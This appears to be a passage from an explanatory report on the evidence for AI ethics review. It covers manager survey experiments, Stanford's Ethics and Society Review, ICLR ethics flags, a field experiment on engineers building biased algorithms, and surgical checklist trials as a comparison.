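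| Outcome | Article saying bias is inescapable | Article comparing algorithms with people |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of recommendation to adopt | −0.28 | +0.19 |
| Choice to adopt, if forced to decide | −0.08 | +0.14 |
| Expected likelihood of lawsuits or bad publicity | +0.19 | −0.12 |

A fall of 0.28 would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 39th percentile. The abstract of the published version, by Cowgill and colleagues, describes managers abandoning AI in favour of human review, a slightly stronger claim than these figures support. The first article made participants less enthusiastic, but its effect on the forced choice was too small to distinguish from chance. The effects of the two articles on that choice clearly differed (p = 0.0008).

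The figures for the human process mattered more than either article. Participants who saw these figures recommended the algorithm 0.65 standard deviations more strongly than participants who heard nothing about them. Some analyses also suggest that people who had read that bias is inescapable were less interested in seeing the comparison.

A review panel could make the same mistake if its checklist covers only whether a system treats groups unequally. It may reject a system that is fairer than current practice and count this as a success. To avoid this, the hospital panel would have to ask how fairly doctors would allocate the places without a model. Cowgill and colleagues add that outsiders find human judgements harder to audit than algorithms, so an organisation that goes back to human review may lower its legal risk without reducing disparities.

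In the second experiment, participants read an expert's report on the algorithm. A favourable report raised recommendations by about 1.1 standard deviations compared with an unfavourable one, a much larger effect than either article had. Some participants saw an otherwise identical report with redundant mathematical notation, a scientific typeface and a physicist instead of a sociologist as its author. When the report was unfavourable, these changes lowered the choice to adopt by a further 0.21 standard deviations. When it was favourable, their net effect on that choice was indistinguishable from zero (0.27 − 0.21 = 0.06). If real panels behave the same way, an objection may carry more weight because of who writes it and how technical it looks.

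All of these participants made hypothetical decisions in an online survey, with no colleagues to persuade or budget to lose. Both papers are therefore better evidence of first reactions than of what an organisation would eventually do.

### A review that holds back the money

Two evaluations have examined whether ethics review changes real projects, one for review at the start of the work and one for review near the end. Both cover research projects, so their findings may not apply to commercial products.

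The early review is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which researchers who win a grant from the university's AI institute must complete before they receive the money. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, in which a panel considered 41 proposals. Applicants submit a statement of about a page with their grant application, describing the project's main risks to society, the principles they will use to reduce those risks, and how they have built the principles into the design. The funding programme first chooses the proposals it wants to support. The panel, whose members come from subjects such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and history, then reads the statements and can ask for changes or suggest collaborators, but the programme makes the final decision.

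The panel sent back all the large proposals and 29 per cent of the smaller ones for at least one more round. One of the large proposals was for an AI tutor, and the panel raised a problem very similar to the one with the hospital's medical bills. If the system learned to keep students engaged for as long as possible, it might concentrate on those who were easiest to retain and neglect groups with high drop-out rates. The researchers replied that they wanted to study this question as part of the project. They promised to work with experts on educational equity, test the system on diverse groups, and design it on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. The panel accepted these answers, although the promise to work with experts did not settle what the tutor would learn to maximise.

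The evaluation covers the 35 smaller grants. For 26 of them, panel members raised ethical issues that the researchers had not mentioned. They did so even for 18 of the 25 projects that passed without another round.

Of the researchers who answered a survey about Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, 58 per cent felt that the review had influenced the design of their project. The review's website gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent. Researchers from 12 of the 35 projects did not reply. If the review influenced none of those projects, the share for all 35 would be closer to 38 per cent.

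The interviews, with 16 researchers, give a more sober picture:

- Four could name a concrete change to their project. One team studying buildings reorganised its whole research question around privacy.
- Six had barely started work and expected that the review would influence them later.
- Five saw no effect on their design.
- One said that the panel's comments might have changed the project, but the team had already collected its data.

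The last case is limited but direct evidence for starting early, because even a review before funding was too late for this project.

The evaluation can't show what the researchers would have done without the review. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes beforehand, and some researchers had applied to this programme because it included an ethics review. Respondents also depended on the programme for funding, although researchers from outside it conducted the interviews. Nobody inspected the finished systems, so a project's design may have changed on paper without changing the resulting model.

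All the survey respondents said they would submit to the review again. This matters if reviews are repeated, because researchers who resent a process will probably put less effort into it the second time. Respondents may have been willing partly because the work was light. Nobody interviewed wanted a shorter statement, but nearly all said they would not have had time for much more.

The process has since grown. Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers. The panel or the applicants had identified bias as a risk in 80 per cent of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent, and worsening inequality in 60 per cent. The submission includes no new measurement of how often these concerns led to changes in a project.

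It does describe one project whose researchers did more than the panel required. They planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and an example in the statement's instructions helped them realise that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned for more advice to the panel, which then developed a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is a single success story from people arguing for the process, but it shows how a written prompt can lead to discussion that continues well after the form is complete.

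### Objections after the research is finished

Academic conferences review ethics much later, usually after researchers have collected their data and run most of their experiments. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethical concerns. They flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026.

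Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, examined what authors did about these flags once the reviewers no longer had any power over them. Starting from 1,857 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn, they identified 446 later public versions by matching titles, authors and abstracts and checking every likely pair by hand. They then compared the part that the reviewer had criticised in the two versions of each paper.

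| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of limitations or harms | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or tests | 5 | 1.1% |

In 83 per cent of cases, the research itself stayed the same. In the other 17 per cent, authors made changes such as removing personal identifiers, obtaining consent or adding a safety test.

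The true effect of a flag could be larger or smaller than 17 per cent. It could be larger because the sample would miss authors who abandoned a project after the criticism, or who fixed the problem and had their paper accepted the first time. It could be smaller because some authors may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Nishi and colleagues did not compare flagged papers with similar unflagged ones, so they can't say how often authors would have added a safety test anyway. Some flags were probably mistaken, and in those cases the authors were right to leave the research alone.

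To learn more about the reasons, the researchers read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. The researchers also invited 25 authors to an interview, but only three agreed. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. This author described peer review as closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

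Stanford's 58 per cent and ICLR's 17 per cent don't show that early review works more than three times as well, because the first figure comes from researchers' opinions of their own projects and the second from outsiders comparing documents. A fairer comparison for the ICLR figure is the share of Stanford interviewees who could name a concrete change, which was four out of 16, or 25 per cent. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 52 per cent. The reviewers' powers also differ. Stanford's panel can recommend against releasing the money, whereas an ICLR reviewer whose objection leads to a rejection has no say over where the paper goes next. The results are compatible with a large advantage for early review, but they don't distinguish the effect of timing from the effect of controlling the budget.

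The conference study also complicates the argument that checklists should be repeated because a new panel can catch what the last one missed. In most of the 25 histories, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. When the authors submit the paper elsewhere, the new reviewers may not notice the problem and don't know that anyone else did.

Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit. An independent ethics reviewer would then reconsider the concern without seeing the original review. A company can do this more easily because its panels belong to the same organisation and can keep a list of unresolved objections.

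### Bias in the finished model

The main evidence on finished models is a field experiment reported in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020). About 400 machine learning engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's maths test scores from the sort of personal details found on a job application. They then applied their algorithms to the same 20,000 people, producing 8.2 million predictions that the researchers could check against real scores.

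About 80 per cent of the engineers were attending a university machine learning bootcamp, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers the researchers hired online. The bootcamp participants were not complete beginners, and 31 per cent had already worked as software engineers at a well-known company.

The data came from an international survey of adult skills. The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups. According to the trial's registration, also titled *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the biased data had the kind of selection bias against women that an engineer might find in a dataset chosen for convenience.

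| Training data | Help the engineers received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | None | Less bias than with the biased data |
| Biased | None | The comparison group |
| Biased | A short, non-technical reminder that the data might be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because of lower variance |
| Biased | The reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct the data | Less bias if engineers understood the advice, but most did not follow it |

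Better data helped most, and the researchers concluded that biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with good data spent more hours on the task and responded more to the rewards offered, perhaps because they could see that their work was making a difference.

The result for the reminder needs some explanation, because more accurate predictions can be just as unfair. For a group of people, the average squared error of a set of predictions has two parts:

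mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the average amount by which the predictions for a group are too high or too low, and variance is how widely the errors scatter around that average. Suppose an algorithm's predictions for women are 10 points too low on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 20. The mean squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder makes the engineer take more care and the standard deviation falls to 15, the mean squared error falls to 10² + 15² = 325. That is about a third lower, but the predictions for women are still 10 points too low on average.

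The reminder in the experiment improved accuracy mainly by making the predictions less erratic, and little of the gain came from reducing bias. A company that measured only overall accuracy would have concluded that the reminder had worked, and might have reported it as a success for fairness.

The engineers in the experiment read a warning once, alone, and nobody asked them to respond. A checklist goes further because the team has to answer it, and a panel can reject the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a well-run review would fail to reduce bias. But some items on real checklists are little more than reminders. A question that begins "Have we considered" prompts an engineer to think about bias without providing any new data or method for reducing it.

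In the group given technical guidance, the engineers who understood the advice reduced bias. However, most of the group did not follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The successful engineers may have been more skilled to begin with, so the experiment doesn't prove that everyone would have benefited from following the advice. A panel that tells a team to correct its data would be wise to check that someone on the team knows how.

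These results indirectly support asking about data early. If representative data reduces bias more than warnings or instructions do, a panel can help most by making sure the team gets such data. It has to do this before data collection ends, as the Stanford researcher with the finished dataset found. But the engineers in the experiment were given better data for free, while a real team would need money and time to collect it, which a checklist can't provide.

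The task also leaves out the kind of mistake the hospital made, because the engineers all predicted real maths scores, which were what the researchers wanted to know. The hospital's database could have included every patient and still recorded bills instead of illness, so representative data would not have helped its model. The engineers also earned grades or prizes for accurate predictions about a representative group of people, which gave them a direct incentive to overcome the bias in their data, unlike a company team rewarded for meeting a deadline.

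The researchers also found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased algorithms. But engineers of the same gender tended to make similar errors, especially two men, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman gave better results than averaging those of two men. If something similar is true of people who review projects, a mixed panel helps because its members make different mistakes. Appointing one person from an under-represented group and expecting them to notice everything the others missed would help less. However, a panel's chair can't average reviewers' opinions like numbers.

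### Deaths and complications in surgery

No published trial has measured whether an AI ethics checklist reduces harm to the people a system affects. Surgical checklists, the model for some of the first AI checklists, have much better evidence.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, spread over three pauses. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity and the operation. Before the first incision, they introduce themselves, discuss what could go wrong and check that the patient has had any antibiotics needed. Before the patient leaves the operating room, they count the instruments and sponges and discuss the patient's recovery.

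Three large studies give quite different impressions of the surgical safety checklist. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Alex Haynes and co-authors reported the results of introducing it at eight hospitals in eight countries. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and co-authors examined 101 hospitals after the province had made hospitals report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Arvid Haugen and co-authors reported a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals.

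| Study | Cases without the checklist | Cases with it | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes, eight countries | 3,733 | 3,955 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
| Urbach, Ontario | 109,341 | 106,370 | 0.71% → 0.65% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Haugen, Norway | 2,212 | 2,263 | 1.6% → 1.0% | 19.9% → 11.5% |

Both falls in the first study were statistically significant, but neither fall in the Ontario study was. In Norway, the fall in complications was significant but the overall fall in deaths was not.

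Haynes and co-authors compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, without a control group. Anything else that improved during those months would have made the checklist look more effective. Staff also knew researchers were collecting data on them, which may have made them more careful.

The Ontario study has the same before-and-after design but is much larger. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 20 per cent in the odds of death to a slight rise, but not with the near-halving in the first study. Ontario's hospitals had lower death rates at the start, so they had less room to improve. It may also have mattered that the first eight hospitals had local teams who wanted the checklist to work and trained their colleagues, while many in Ontario were responding to a government requirement. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in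 nearly every operation, which suggests that a high completion rate does not guarantee a large benefit.

The Norwegian trial is the best evidence that a surgical checklist can prevent harm. Haugen and co-authors introduced the checklist in one surgical specialty after another, in random order. They compared specialties that had started using it with those that had not, so a general improvement in the hospitals is much less likely to explain the result. But the trial covered only two hospitals, and staff knew whether they were using the checklist.

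### What surgery can and can't tell AI developers

The most useful lesson for AI is that the same checklist can reduce harm in one place and make no measurable difference in another. An organisation can't assume that a checklist that worked elsewhere will work for its own staff, especially if the first users were volunteers and its staff are not. A government that requires AI checklists is in a similar position to Ontario's. It can count the completed forms, but it would have to measure what happens to people to know whether the forms help.

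Much of the surgical checklist's effect probably depends on conditions that AI projects lack. Surgeons know that antibiotics given at the right time prevent infections, so the checklist only has to make sure that somebody gives them. Many ethics questions have no established remedy. A panel may agree that the hospital's model should treat equally ill patients equally and still disagree about how to measure illness. Madaio and colleagues had this difference in mind when they compared AI ethics to structural engineering instead of surgery.

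The surgical trials also tested something different from Lavin and colleagues' advice. The surgical team answers new questions at each of the three pauses, so the trials support having separate questions for each stage of the work. They don't show that a team benefits from answering the same questions again. Surgical teams do repeat the whole list, but for a new patient each time. An AI team that repeats its checklist at ten reviews answers for the same project each time, which makes it much easier to copy the old answers.

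Harm from surgery is also easier to count than harm from a biased model. A surgical infection usually appears within weeks, in a patient the hospital has on record. Patients who miss out on extra care because of a biased model may never learn that it ranked them, and their illness may get worse for many other reasons.

A trial of AI checklists would therefore probably have to measure bias in the finished model instead of harm. It would need many projects even then. Suppose 20 per cent of projects without a checklist produce a seriously biased system, and a checklist would halve this to 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about

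(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

projects in each group, or nearly 400 altogether. That is roughly the number of AI systems on the Canadian government's entire register. A trial that compared one review with several would need even more projects if the extra reviews made a smaller difference than having a checklist at all.

Few organisations have that many projects, but a large company or government could borrow the Norwegian design. Most organisations already introduce new review processes a few departments at a time. If they chose the order at random, they could compare departments that had started using the checklist with those that had not. Evaluators who did not know which projects had used the checklist could then test the finished models on the same measures, including whether each model's target suited its purpose. This design would need more projects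 than calculated, because projects in the same department tend to resemble each other. Beyond the testing, it would add little cost, because the organisation had already planned to introduce the checklist.
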